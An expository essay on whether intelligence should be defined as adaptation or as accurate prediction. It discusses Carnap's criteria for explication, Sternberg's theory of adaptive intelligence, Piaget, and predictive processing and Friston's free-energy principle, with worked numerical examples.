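# Defining intelligence as adaptation or as lower prediction error, and the objections to such definitions

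## What does it mean to define intelligence as adaptation or as lower prediction error?

Intelligence usually means the abilities with which people and other animals learn, reason and deal with problems, but psychologists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have not agreed on a definition. One proposal defines it as adaptation, so an organism or machine is intelligent to the extent that it adjusts successfully to its environment. A newer proposal defines it as accurate prediction. A system is then more intelligent the smaller its prediction error, which is the difference between what it expected to sense and what it sensed.

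### A century of definitions

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published a symposium in which psychologists explained what they thought intelligence was and how research should proceed. Colvin, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, began with a phrase already in use, "general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life", which he found too narrow because it overemphasized problems. He found the simpler "mental adaptability to environment" too broad in one respect, because it included the instincts of ants, bees and wasps. He preferred to equate intelligence with the capacity to learn, and he called people intelligent to the extent that they have learned, or can learn, to adjust to their environment. Rudolf Pintner, another contributor, thought of intelligence as an individual's ability "to adapt himself adequately to relatively new situations in life".

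Later psychologists kept adaptation in their definitions but often listed other abilities alongside it. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, quote the test designer David Wechsler, who in the 1940s described intelligence as a global capacity to act purposefully, to think rationally and "to deal effectively with his environment". In *Intelligence*, the 1996 report of an American Psychological Association task force, Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues wrote that people differ in their ability "to adapt effectively to the environment", as well as in their ability to understand complex ideas, learn from experience, reason, and overcome obstacles by taking thought. Someone can accept either statement and still deny that intelligence is only adaptation.

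The psychologist Robert Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, describes intelligence as "at its core a concept that concerns adaptive behavior" and thinks that almost all definitions agree on this. But Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions from reference works, psychologists and AI researchers, and only about a quarter of them contain "adapt", "adjust" or a related word. The others mostly mention learning, reasoning, knowledge or reaching goals. Sternberg's answer is that people learn and reason in order to adapt, so these definitions include the means and leave out the end. However, someone who defines intelligence as the ability to reason need not accept that the purpose of reasoning is to adapt.

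The proposal to define intelligence as lower prediction error grew out of predictive processing, a theory of the brain. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, traces the proposal mainly to the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who argued in 2013 that the brain's most important job is to predict the world around it, check the predictions and reduce the errors. Defenders of the theory have since proposed that intelligence can at least be approximated as accurate prediction. Chen gives the example of a student who moves house and allows thirty minutes for the walk to school. After twenty minutes she is only halfway, so she revises her estimate, sees that she will be late, and starts to run.

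The student's walk also shows that "lower prediction error" is ambiguous. It could mean having low error now or being able to reduce error. A neighbour who has walked the same route for years predicts it with almost no error, so the neighbour is more intelligent on the first reading, though the student may be on the second. Colvin's definition and a vocabulary test differ in a similar way, since the definition concerns the capacity to learn and the test measures what a person has already learned.

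### Three senses of "adaptation"

"Adaptation" is harder to define, because biologists and psychologists use it for different things. An evolutionary adaptation is a trait that spread in a population because it helped its bearers survive and reproduce. The word also names the process that produces such traits. Sternberg quotes a biological definition that uses this evolutionary sense, in which a species "becomes fitted to its environment" through natural selection. An individual adaptation is a change in one organism or system, within its lifetime, that makes it do better in its surroundings. Learning is the main example, and Colvin and Pintner clearly mean this kind of adaptation. Adaptedness is the state of being well suited to one's surroundings, however that came about. Because it is a relation between an organism and its surroundings, an unchanged organism can lose it when those surroundings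 change.

Sternberg's example of the cockroach shows why the sense of "adaptation" matters. If "Cockroaches are intelligent, because they are so well adapted" refers to evolutionary adaptation, the evidence for it is that cockroaches have survived for roughly 300 million years. That is a fact about the lineage, and it applies equally to a cockroach that never learns anything. If the sentence refers to individual adaptation, the lineage's survival is irrelevant, and what matters is whether a particular cockroach changes its behaviour after a cupboard that used to hold food turns up empty. If it refers to adaptedness, it may be true of a cockroach in a warm kitchen but false of the same animal on an ice sheet.

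Sternberg does not want to call cockroaches intelligent in the ordinary sense, so he widens adaptation to include reshaping one's environment and finding a new one. The meaning of adaptation can also shift between his definitions. His 2011 definition, which Gignac and Szodorai quote, combines learning from experience with adapting to the surrounding environment, and it reads naturally as a description of individuals. His 2019 theory ties intelligence to biological adaptation and to the survival of genes or species. Evidence that a person learns quickly does not show that the person's behaviour helps the species survive, or vice versa.

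### What a definition can be asked to do

A dictionary reports how people already use a word, which is of limited help with "intelligence" because people use it loosely. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a more ambitious task, explication, which consists in "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The everyday concept is the explicandum and its replacement is the explicatum. Carnap thought we should ask whether an explication is satisfactory, and more satisfactory than its rivals, because it makes little sense to ask whether it is right or wrong.

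Carnap named four criteria for a new concept: similarity, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Similarity means that people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and easy to test but isn't what anyone meant by the word. Exactness requires clear rules of use that connect the concept with others in science. Chen faults the Cambridge Dictionary here for defining intelligence partly through "understand", a word no clearer than "intelligence". Fruitfulness is the power to support general laws. Temperature is highly fruitful, but Carnap observed that some quantities in psychology were not. Researchers defined them exactly by describing a test, found no laws that linked the scores to anything else, and dropped them. Simplicity mainly helps to choose between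 concepts that do equally well on the other criteria. All four criteria are matters of degree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*.

Carnap's example was "fish", which in older usage covered more or less whatever lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, Piscis, which excludes aquatic mammals. The replacement went against ordinary usage in clear cases, but it was worth it because the remaining animals have more in common, so zoologists can make more general statements about them.

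The whale example shows that a departure from ordinary use does not by itself refute a definition of intelligence. If a definition counts bacteria as intelligent, an objector can rightly say that it departs from ordinary use, but a defender can reply that people once classed whales as fish. The defender must then explain what the departure achieves. Such departures must also be limited, since Carnap wanted the new concept to be usable in most cases where the old one was used.

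Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher of ordinary language, objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a clearer question is progress even if the old one disappears. Strawson's objection has some force for intelligence, because a person who wonders whether an octopus is intelligent may learn a lot about its prediction errors and still feel that nobody has answered the question.

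Disputes over definitions may also last so long because people are defining different concepts. Carnap found that theorists who seemed to disagree about probability often meant different things by it, either the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis or the relative frequency of an event in the long run. No single definition could serve both. Something similar may be true of intelligence. The 1996 task force wrote about how individual people differ, while Sternberg's cockroach example compares species.

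### How two definitions fare on Carnap's criteria

Chen applies the four criteria to six candidate definitions to find one that allows fair comparison between humans and AI systems. Adaptation does very well on simplicity but badly on similarity, because it counts too many things as intelligent. Chen's examples are viruses that infect several host species, tardigrades (microscopic animals that survive freezing and high pressure) and jumping spiders that vary their hunting movements with the prey. The tardigrade's toughness is an evolved trait, so it counts against the evolutionary reading of adaptation but not against Colvin's emphasis on learning. The spider is a doubtful counterexample to either, since many people would call a flexible hunter slightly intelligent.

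Chen also finds the definition inexact, because adaptation in living things means gaining an advantage in survival or reproduction, and a machine has no such advantage to gain. Chen proposes judging adaptation by how far a skill extends. If a person and an AI system both learn to recognise faces in Japan and then succeed in Kenya and the Netherlands, both have adapted. But the AI system may not have changed after its training. Its success shows that it was already suited to the new settings, which is adaptedness, and is not evidence of individual adaptation. Chen's objection on fruitfulness is that some theorists want to add up a subject's results over every environment, which nobody can list. Chen concludes that successful adaptation is "more the result of intelligence than its definition".

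The prediction definition scores higher on fruitfulness. Researchers can check whether a forecast came true and record signals of prediction error in the human brain, and a system that predicts well in a test will probably predict well in similar conditions outside it. Chen's main objection is again about similarity. If two people foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, the definition counts them as equally intelligent. It would also count a weather-forecasting system as intelligent. Chen therefore also requires the ability to benefit from one's predictions.

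These verdicts depend on Chen's purpose. A biologist who wants to compare species might care little whether "adaptation" applies neatly to machines, and might gladly accept some odd results about tardigrades in exchange for a link to evolutionary theory. Carnap's method allows this, because one everyday concept can have several explications for different purposes.

### Defining, explaining and measuring

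A definition of intelligence settles what the word applies to, but it doesn't explain why some creatures have intelligence or how to measure it. Pintner defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to fairly new situations, and within a few lines he traced that ability to the "general modifiability of the nervous system", which is a claim about causes. If physiologists found that the ability depends on something else, Pintner would have to withdraw the explanation but could keep the definition.

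"Intelligence is adaptation" is a definition, while "intelligence is *an* adaptation" is a historical hypothesis that intelligence spread because it helped its bearers survive and reproduce. A biologist can hold this hypothesis and still define intelligence as the capacity to reason.

Predictive processing differs in the same way from the definition it inspired. It is a theory of how brains work, and someone could accept it while defining intelligence as Gignac and Szodorai do, as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal by perceptual and cognitive processes. Prediction would then be the means by which brains achieve goals. Someone could also define intelligence as accurate prediction and believe that brains predict by some method other than predictive processing. Chen blurs this distinction by praising prediction as an "implementation-level" definition that explains the others.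 That is a merit in an explanation, but it does not show that the word "intelligence" means accurate prediction.

The psychologist Edwin Boring declared that intelligence is "what is measured by intelligence tests", which makes the measuring procedure the definition. Chen reads this as a deliberate choice to accept a narrow concept to gain a firm starting point for research. The definition excludes infants and dogs, who cannot take the tests. Terman (1921), in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, had already warned against defining intelligence solely by success on a given scale, because no existing scale could cover every kind of material at every level. Gignac and Szodorai give separate definitions, an abstract one for the concept and an operational one that specifies a novel, standardised task with objectively correct answers.

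Colvin noted that vocabulary and arithmetic tests call for little ingenuity and measure the ability to learn only indirectly, through what people have already learned. They are therefore valid only if everyone who takes them has had a common opportunity to learn the material. A child who fails a vocabulary test because nobody taught her the words may learn as fast as other children, in which case she is just as intelligent by Colvin's definition, despite her score.

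## Why do some theorists identify intelligence with adaptation?

Theorists who identify intelligence with adaptation usually begin with biology. Every organism has to adjust to its surroundings to stay alive, and they see thinking as an elaborate way of adjusting. Jean Piaget, a Swiss psychologist who studied how children's thinking develops, tried to show how simple bodily adjustment could lead to reasoning.

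### Intelligence as a balance

Piaget described two processes, assimilation and accommodation, which he treated in *The Construction of Reality in the Child* (1955) as opposite poles of one interaction between organism and environment. In assimilation, a child fits a new experience into a scheme, a pattern of action or thought she already has. In accommodation, she changes the scheme because the experience does not fit. In an example from Temple University lecture slides, an infant sees a rattle and recognises it as something to shake. If she later shakes a cup of milk, she will have to alter the scheme, perhaps by learning to keep some things level.

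A child needs both assimilation and accommodation, because with only the first she would shake everything she could lift and learn nothing from the spills, and with only the second she would have no settled habits to bring to the next object. Piaget thought that children reach a temporary balance between the two processes, lose it when they have new experiences, and restore it by building better schemes. He defined intelligence as the equilibrium towards which these adaptations tend.

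Assimilation and accommodation occur both when an infant learns to grasp and when a scientist revises a theory, so on this account there is no obvious point where adaptation ends and intelligence begins. But according to the Whitehead Research Project's *Jean Piaget (1896–1980)*, Piaget held that intelligence starts as the organism's capacity to adapt and that qualitatively new capacities for adaptation then emerge.

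A stable balance isn't always a sign of intelligence, though. A conspiracy theorist who reads every contrary fact as further proof of the plot has a stable scheme. Piaget could answer that this person assimilates too much and accommodates too little, but we need another standard to say how much accommodation is enough, such as whether the person's beliefs are true or help them get by.

### Why a varied environment calls for cognition

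Piaget explained how an individual adapts, while the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith asked why there are minds at all. In *Naturalism and teleology* (1996), he proposed the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to enable an agent "to deal with environmental complexity". Seth, in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, explains that by a thing's function Godfrey-Smith means the effect that explains why the thing is there, usually through some process of selection. A heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. On this thesis, cognition is an evolutionary adaptation to complex surroundings.

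Godfrey-Smith uses "complexity" to mean variety. An environment is complex if it has many different states, so a desert that is equally hot every day is simple in this sense, even if it is hard to live in. An organism is complex if it can do many different things.

Godfrey-Smith argues that variety in the environment makes cognition useful only under two conditions. Something distant or hidden must vary in a way that matters to the organism's well-being, and it must have a stable relation to something the organism can observe.

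Suppose an animal finds equal numbers of wholesome and poisonous berries, and gains one point for each wholesome berry it eats and loses one for each poisonous berry. It gains nothing on average by eating either every berry or none. If colour indicates the kind of berry correctly eight times in ten, an animal that eats only berries of the right colour gains an average of 0.3 points per berry found (0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2). If colour is no better than chance, the animal again gains nothing on average. If all the berries are wholesome, the selective animal does worse than one that eats every berry, because it rejects a fifth of the good food.

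Godfrey-Smith claims only that environmental complexity is necessary for cognition. A species can live in a varied environment without evolving cognition. In *Complex individuals, complex populations* (1996) he compares simple populations of complex individuals with complex populations of simple individuals. A species can cope with variable winters if each animal grows a thicker coat when it turns cold, or if the species has a mixture of thick-coated and thin-coated animals, none of which adjusts to the weather.

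Seth complains that Godfrey-Smith uses "cognition" vaguely, sometimes for perception, memory and decision making, and sometimes for something closer to a way of keeping the body stable. Seth also recalls Herbert Simon's imaginary ant, whose one rule is to turn away from any clump of sand in its path. Its track across a beach looks intricate because the beach is uneven, so complicated behaviour in a complicated place is weak evidence of a complicated mind.

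Fred Keijzer and Argyris Arnellos also challenge the thesis, arguing that animals may first have acquired their basic equipment for sensing and moving in order to coordinate their own bodies. If so, coping with a varied environment explains how animals later used this equipment, but not its origin. In 2017, Godfrey-Smith still saw value in the thesis but thought he had been wrong to place it on one side of the general dispute over whether to explain organisms by their surroundings or by their internal organisation.

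Even if the thesis is true, defining intelligence takes a further step. One could argue that we should judge a thing by how well it performs its function, so the creature that copes better with variety is more intelligent. This argument favours flexible behaviour over toughness, which helps avoid counting the tardigrade's hardiness as intelligence. It may also lead us to credit very simple creatures with some intelligence. Lyon, in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, finds support for the thesis in bacteria, whose genomes tend to contain more signalling proteins when they live in more complex surroundings.

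### Changing oneself, changing the world, or leaving

Godfrey-Smith traces his thesis to two earlier philosophers who disagreed about what coping involves. Herbert Spencer described life as a continuous adjustment of internal relations to external ones, so the organism takes on the pattern of its surroundings. John Dewey thought organisms also intervene in their surroundings and alter the conditions that caused the problem. Godfrey-Smith prefers Dewey's version.

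Sternberg's theory of adaptive intelligence similarly separates "narrow" adaptation, which is changing oneself to fit the environment, from broad adaptation, which also includes shaping the environment and selecting a new one. An employee with an unreasonable manager, for example, can learn to work around him, get the rules changed, or find another job. Cockroaches do little shaping or selecting, so they rank low on broad adaptation.

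The boundaries between these options are less clear than they look. *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments* (Bedau, 1996) describes a simulated world in which agents can only move and eat, and food never moves or runs out. Only one agent can occupy a place at a time, so each move changes which places the agent's neighbours can reach, and their responses then change the first agent's surroundings. Almost any creature with neighbours shapes its environment to some extent, so Sternberg needs to say what kind of shaping is intelligent.

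In the article *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), Sternberg divides adaptive intelligence into four parts. People use creative skills to produce new ideas, analytical skills to check that the ideas are sound, and practical skills to put them to use and persuade others of their value. They use wisdom to direct all of this towards a common good, balancing their own interests with those of others and of larger groups, over the long and the short term, with the help of "positive ethical values". Sternberg treats these parts as a collection of skills, attitudes and behaviours, and denies that a single quantity lies behind them.

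Much of Sternberg's evidence concerns culture and practical skill. He and his co-workers found Yup'ik children in Alaska who could drive a dog sled for scores of miles across winter tundra without obvious landmarks, a journey he thinks would kill most of their teachers. Luria, a Soviet psychologist, found that peasants in Soviet Asia did badly on hypothetical reasoning tasks because they rejected the tasks as silly. Sternberg concludes that people everywhere use the same basic mental processes, such as recognising a problem and monitoring a solution, but that a fair test must look for them in the tasks that a culture sets.

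Sternberg also claims that tests of practical intelligence correlate only weakly with general intelligence, the common factor that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He says that both kinds of test predict success about equally well. In 2003 Linda Gottfredson, an American psychologist who defends the importance of general intelligence, argued that this claim rested on a small set of poorly documented studies and on selective reporting, and that Sternberg had ignored much contrary evidence. Sternberg defended his research programme in a reply in the same journal. In related work on scientific reasoning, he concedes that he tested only Cornell students, whose general intelligence varies little, and that the correlations would probably be higher in a broader group.

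### Sternberg's paradox

Sternberg's main argument for a new concept of intelligence begins with the question of how, if intelligence is adaptation, a more intelligent species can do more to destroy the conditions it needs. Average IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, and over the same period people built nuclear weapons, overused antibiotics until some stopped working, and polluted the air on a scale he links to 4.2 million deaths a year. He does not think less intelligent people are simply to blame, because general intelligence and scientific literacy predict people's views on climate change poorly.

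Sternberg argues against the view that general intelligence has nothing to do with adaptation by saying that a species that drove itself extinct would leave nobody to judge the matter. He also asks what intelligence is for, if not adaptation. His remark about extinction is weak, because a claim can be true even if nobody is left to assess it. In answer to his question, intelligence may serve whatever goals people have, including destructive ones.

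A more popular answer is that intelligence helps individuals adapt, whether or not it helps the species. Sternberg objects that researchers have no clear account of individual success. They use school grades, income and job ratings, which matter more in some cultures than in others. This is a good objection to those measures, but researchers could choose better ones for each setting. He also calls individual adaptation "a biologically vacuous concept" because, he says, evolutionary biologists are interested in species and larger groups. This is mistaken, because natural selection works largely through differences in survival and reproduction between individuals, and most biologists distrust explanations of a trait by its benefit to the species.

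If intelligence is adaptation, it matters whether success is measured for the individual or for the group. Sternberg's *Adaptive Intelligence* illustrates this with the tragedy of the commons, in which farmers who share a pasture each graze too many cattle until the grass is gone. Suppose there are ten farmers, and an extra cow earns its owner 1 unit but does 2 units of damage, which all ten share equally. A farmer who adds a cow gains 0.8, but if all ten add one, each gains 1 and loses 2. Sternberg asks how intelligent the farmers were.

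The farmers may have been very intelligent. A farmer who understands the whole problem and keeps his cow at home still loses 1.8 if the other nine do not, so thinking harder does not help him unless he can get the others to agree. Sternberg can reply that reaching such an agreement is a way of shaping the environment, and that adaptive intelligence is collective as well as individual. But then the ruin of the pasture is evidence of how well the group cooperates, and much weaker evidence of how intelligent any one farmer is.

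Sternberg also considers the idea that intelligent life always destroys itself, which some writers have used to explain why no aliens have visited Earth. He rejects it, arguing that intelligence is adaptive by definition and so could not be fatal to every advanced species. Anyone who seriously proposes the idea disputes that definition, so his reply is unlikely to persuade them.

The last possibility is that greed, narcissism or foolishness explains the damage, and that people can be intelligent without being wise. Sternberg tried to solve this by making wisdom part of intelligence, but he admits that this only partly works. A weapon designer could score 10 out of 10 for creative, analytical and practical skill and 0 for wisdom. Averaging the four scores gives him 7.5, so he still looks intelligent while he prepares to destroy humanity. Sternberg sees that the result would change only if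 a high score required wisdom.

This last answer seems the best one, and it does not need Sternberg's repair. We already call people clever but greedy, or brilliant but foolish. Sternberg himself distinguishes general intelligence from adaptive intelligence, and a species can without contradiction have a lot of one and little of the other. The remaining disagreement is about which of them should be called "intelligence". The evidence that humans are maladapted is also partly a forecast. The human population grew from under 2.6 billion in 1950 to about 7.5 billion when Sternberg wrote his book, which looks like success if we count only survival and reproduction so far.

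### Testing people against world problems

If adaptive intelligence is a real ability, we should be able to assess it. IQ tests compare each person with others who took the same test. In *Criterion-Referenced Assessment of Intelligence as Adaptation to the Environment*, Sternberg, Chowkase and colleagues (2022) propose judging people against a fixed standard for how well they respond to problems that humanity must solve. They reason that someone who pollutes less than his neighbours may still pollute far too much.

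They chose the problems by starting with 40 priorities listed by the United Nations and counting keyword results on eight websites, six of which belong to American newspapers. The five priorities with the most agreement were health, children, food, water and population. This is a doubtful way to find the most urgent problems, since newspapers also mention food in restaurant reviews. Climate change, the subject of their sample question, is not among the five.

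The sample question asks what the world should do now about climate change, and why. Expert judges would rate each answer for creativity, analytical strength, practicality and wisdom. The model answer recommends solar panels, cycling, better insulation and washing clothes in cold water. Sternberg and colleagues say there is no single right set of answers, but the judges are to score them against the goal of reducing climate change. A well-argued case for other priorities would presumably do badly. Sternberg and colleagues acknowledge that their standards may be somewhat arbitrary and biased towards richer countries. They report no new data, and nobody had fully developed such a test when they wrote.

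A written answer also leaves out how a person acts, which Sternberg cares about. His book mentions a senator, also a doctor, who kept socialising while he waited for a COVID-19 test result, which turned out to be positive. The senator could probably have written an excellent essay on stopping a pandemic, but Sternberg objects to what he did.

### Does the definition include a moral judgement?

In Sternberg's theory, an employee who invents a profitable but polluting process acts intelligently in his own interest but is not adaptively intelligent. Neither are officials who successfully cover up a case of sexual harassment. Critics can fairly object that these are moral verdicts, and that a theory of intelligence should describe people's abilities, whether or not they use them well.

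Sternberg answers that ordinary intelligence tests depend on values too. Someone decided that completing a number series was worth testing, and he does not see why preventing the destruction of the species is more of a "values issue" than that. He is right that people use values when they choose what to test. But once they have chosen a number series, its correct answer is the same whether the test-taker is kind or cruel. In his theory, values also help decide whether an answer is good.

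Sternberg might instead rely on biology, since survival matters to every species whatever its culture. That defence works for climate change but not for the harassment case, because a species can survive many unpunished crimes. An oppressive government might even protect the climate better than a just one. Survival and the common good are different standards, and Sternberg sometimes uses one and sometimes the other.

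Sternberg could instead treat goodness as a fact about how people use intelligence. He and his colleagues already distinguish practical intelligence, which people use to get whatever they want, from adaptive intelligence, which serves a common good. He went further in this direction in a 2024 article. According to Progress Focused's *Why a universal definition of intelligence is impossible*, he wrote that the ability to adapt can have destructive results, and gave as examples dictators who gained power by manipulation. This view makes his theory easier to accept, but it removes his reason for denying that the polluting inventor is intelligent.

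### Adapting to a harmful society

A person can also adapt too well to a bad environment. A clerk in a police state might learn what his superiors want to hear, inform on his neighbours and get promoted, while a colleague who refuses to do so loses her job. If intelligence is narrow adaptation, the clerk is the more intelligent of the two.

On Sternberg's broader account, she could show some intelligence by trying to change the society or escape from it. He also counts willingness to defy the crowd as part of creativity, citing Solomon Asch's finding that people will go along with a group's judgement even when they know it is wrong. However, the head of the secret police shapes his environment far more effectively than she does, and he may have defied many people on his way up. Of the four parts of adaptive intelligence, only wisdom, where Sternberg put the moral judgement, clearly counts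 against him. If Sternberg keeps wisdom in the definition, he has to defend calling a capable villain unintelligent. If he removes it, he has to accept that the clerk and the police chief are intelligent, as most people would probably say.

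## Why do others identify intelligence with accurate prediction?

The police chief poses no problem for a theorist who identifies intelligence with accurate prediction. He is intelligent to the extent that he foresees who will inform, who will resist and what his superiors will reward, whatever we think of him. This definition needs no idea of a common good, because a forecast is right or wrong whatever it is used for. Most of its defenders arrive at it through predictive processing.

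### Predict, compare, correct

According to predictive processing, the brain has a model of the things that cause its sensations and uses it to predict what it will sense next. It then compares the prediction with the signal from the senses and uses any difference, called the prediction error, to correct the model.

The size of the correction should depend on how reliable the prediction and the signal are. Theorists measure reliability by precision, the inverse of variance, so errors in a steady signal carry more weight than errors in a noisy one. Suppose a bird expects a branch to be 10 metres away, with a variance of 4, and its eyes then put the branch at 14 metres, with a variance of 1. The expectation has a precision of 1/4 = 0.25 and the reading a precision of 1. The prediction error is 4 metres, and the bird should correct its estimate by the reading's share of the total precision,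 which is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8:

new estimate = 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2

In fog the variances might be reversed. The reading's share would then be 0.2, and the bird should move its estimate only to 10.8.

The estimate of 13.2 also minimizes the total weighted error. An estimate x differs from the expectation by x − 10 and from the reading by x − 14. If we square each difference, multiply it by its precision, and add the results, the total is 0.25(x − 10)² + (x − 14)². This is 16 if the bird ignores its eyes, 4 if it ignores its expectation, and 3.2 at 13.2.

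A brain would have to make predictions at many levels at once. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, describe a hierarchy in which higher levels predict large, slowly changing things and lower levels predict small, fast ones. Someone listening to a friend might predict the topic at a high level and the next sound at a low one. Each level sends predictions down and only errors up, so the brain has much less to process than if it passed on the whole signal.

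Hohwy, in his 2013 book *The Predictive Mind*, and other theorists use the reduction of prediction error to explain perception, action, attention and much else. The computer scientist David Gamez, whose own definition of intelligence draws on such theories, concedes that there is little evidence for them, though he thinks they fit subjective experience and what scientists know about the brain (Gamez (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*). The brain recordings that Chen mentions show that brains register errors, but not that reducing errors is the brain's basic function.

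### Two ways to reduce an error

Chen's student changed her model to fit the world when she revised her estimate of the walk to school. She also started to run, to make her prediction that she would arrive on time come true. Theorists call this use of action active inference.

Poth and colleagues illustrate this idea with temperature control. In a simple controller, a sensor produces a voltage that depends on the temperature, an amplifier compares that voltage with the one for the desired temperature, and the difference drives a device that heats or cools. Poth and colleagues suggest interpreting the desired temperature as a prediction. In a mammal, temperature-sensitive neurons send signals to the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, which, roughly speaking, compares them with a set value. A small error makes blood vessels in the skin narrow or widen, and a larger one causes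 shivering or sweating. The animal can also walk into the shade.

Precision helps determine whether a system revises its model or acts. If a cold dog gave little weight to its expectation of being warm, it could remove the error by expecting to be cold, and it would freeze. On this theory, the dog's body holds the expectation of a normal temperature with such high precision that it keeps the expectation and acts to reduce the error.

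Calling a thermostat's set temperature a prediction stretches the word. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 12 does not forecast that the room will reach 20. If the heater breaks, the gap between the set and actual temperatures stays large, but no forecast has failed. A forecast is accurate if it matches what happens, whereas a set value becomes "accurate" only if the system can bring it about. Anyone who defines intelligence as accurate prediction therefore has to say whether set values count as predictions.

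Theorists also disagree about where the predicting takes place. Hohwy thinks the brain has no direct access to the world and must infer what lies beyond the senses. The philosopher Andy Clark gives the body and its surroundings a larger role. People cannot bend their elbows backwards, which limits the actions they predict, and they build furniture to suit their bodies, so he sees no basic barrier between an agent and its world. Hohwy's view makes it natural to look for intelligence in the brain's model, while Clark's implies that a carpenter may predict well partly because she has arranged her workshop to be predictable.

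### Surprise and free energy

Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist, gives the idea a more general form. He uses the term "surprise" for a technical quantity, which is not a feeling. The surprise of an observation o is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to it:

surprise = −ln p(o)

An observation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9. Friston argues that living things must avoid surprise in this sense because each can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. A living human is very likely to have a body temperature of 37 degrees and very unlikely to have one of 27, so a human who keeps surprise low over time stays within the conditions needed for survival.

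An organism usually can't calculate surprise directly, because to find p(o) it would have to consider every way in which the observation could have come about. Free energy is a substitute that it can calculate, provided that it works with a simple enough guess about the causes. Suppose its model gives a probability p(o, s) to each combination of an observation o and a hidden state of the world s, and that q(s) is its current guess about the hidden state. Its free energy is

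F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)]

where Σ means that we add up the terms for all the hidden states. By the rules of probability, p(o, s) = p(s | o) × p(o), where p(s | o) is the probability of the hidden state given the observation. If we substitute this, and remember that the values of q(s) add up to 1, we get

F = −ln p(o) + Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s | o)]

The term −ln p(o) is the surprise. The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. Free energy is therefore never smaller than surprise, and equals it only when the organism's guess exactly matches the conclusion its evidence supports.

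Suppose a gazelle hears a rustle. Its model gives a 0.5 chance that a lion is there, a 0.9 chance of a rustle if there is a lion, and a 0.1 chance of a rustle from the wind alone if there isn't. The probability of a rustle is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the surprise is about 0.69. If the gazelle keeps its belief in a lion at 0.5, its free energy is about 1.20. If it raises that belief to 0.9, the correct value, its free energy falls to 0.69. It can fall no further, because updating the belief changes neither the model nor the rustle it heard. To lower its surprise in future, the gazelle has to improve its model or go somewhere with fewer rustles.

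According to Friston's free-energy principle, any system that keeps itself in existence behaves as if it minimises free energy. The principle applies to bacteria as well as brains, and some critics argue that it is so general as to be empty. Predictive processing is a narrower account of how brains deal with uncertain input. If all the probability distributions involved are bell-shaped, minimising free energy can amount to minimising precision-weighted squared errors, as in the bird example. But Poth and colleagues cite Sprevak and Smith's warning that there is "no simple logical equivalence" between free energy and prediction error, and that nobody has settled which assumptions connect them in the brain. One can therefore define intelligence as accurate prediction without accepting Friston's principle.

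### Why organisms have to predict

A theory of how brains work does not give us a reason to call prediction intelligence, but Trond Tjøstheim and Andreas Stephens, who work on cognition at Lund University, offered one in 2022. They claim only that we can approximate intelligence as accurate prediction, and they argue from the needs of animals more than from human test scores. By accuracy they mean a combination of trueness and precision. Poth and colleagues explain this with a target, where trueness is how close the average shot comes to the bullseye and precision is how tightly the shots cluster. If a lioness expects prey at a waterhole some time today and antelope arrive at dusk, her prediction is true but imprecise. If she had expected zebra at dawn, her prediction would have been precise but false.

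Tjøstheim and Stephens begin from the fact that bodies are slow. An organism has to maintain homeostasis, which means keeping conditions such as its temperature and energy supply within the limits it needs to survive, and to do this it must act on what it senses. But senses take time to respond, as do signals to cross the nervous system and muscles to move a heavy body. If the world changes faster than the organism can complete this cycle, merely reacting means acting on outdated information.

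Proponents of this view use an example from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. An anti-aircraft gunner who aims at the plane will miss. If the shell takes five seconds to arrive and the plane flies at 100 metres a second, the gunner has to aim 500 metres ahead of it. A lion chasing a swerving antelope has the same problem, and the better it predicts the swerves, the more often it catches its prey. Natural selection should therefore favour accurate prediction wherever an animal's surroundings change faster than its body can respond.

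The argument does not cover every organism. Some bacteria around hydrothermal vents on the sea floor have a stable supply of food and little to avoid. Some anticipation may also not require a stored model. Stepp and Turvey describe systems that stay ahead of others through physical coupling with delayed feedback. Tjøstheim and Stephens answer that such coupling weakens over longer periods, so an animal in a noisy world needs a memory it can replay faster than events unfold.

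Organisms also have to get past obstacles to reach food, mates or safety. A rough prediction is enough if many actions would work, as when an antelope can jump over a fallen tree or walk round it. An opponent that makes its own predictions is a harder obstacle. Crows, for example, hide food and move it around to keep other crows from stealing it. Prey that flees unpredictably is more likely to survive and breed, which favours predators that predict better or that, like lions, surround the prey so that its agility doesn't help. Tjøstheim and Stephens conclude that more complex obstacles require more accurate predictions.

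Brains that predict well need a lot of resources, however. *Information theory, predictability, and the emergence of complex life* (2017) presents a simple model of this trade-off. An agent tries to guess the digits in a string of zeros and ones, which represents its environment. Each guess uses up an amount c of the agent's resources, and each correct guess returns an amount r. If the agent is right with probability p, it gains pr − c per guess on average, so it can survive only if p is greater than c/r. When c is 0.6 and r is 1, an agent that is right half the time loses an average of 0.1 per guess and dies out, while one that is right 80 percent of the time gains 0.2. If the machinery behind the better guesses raised c to 0.85, the second agent would die out too.

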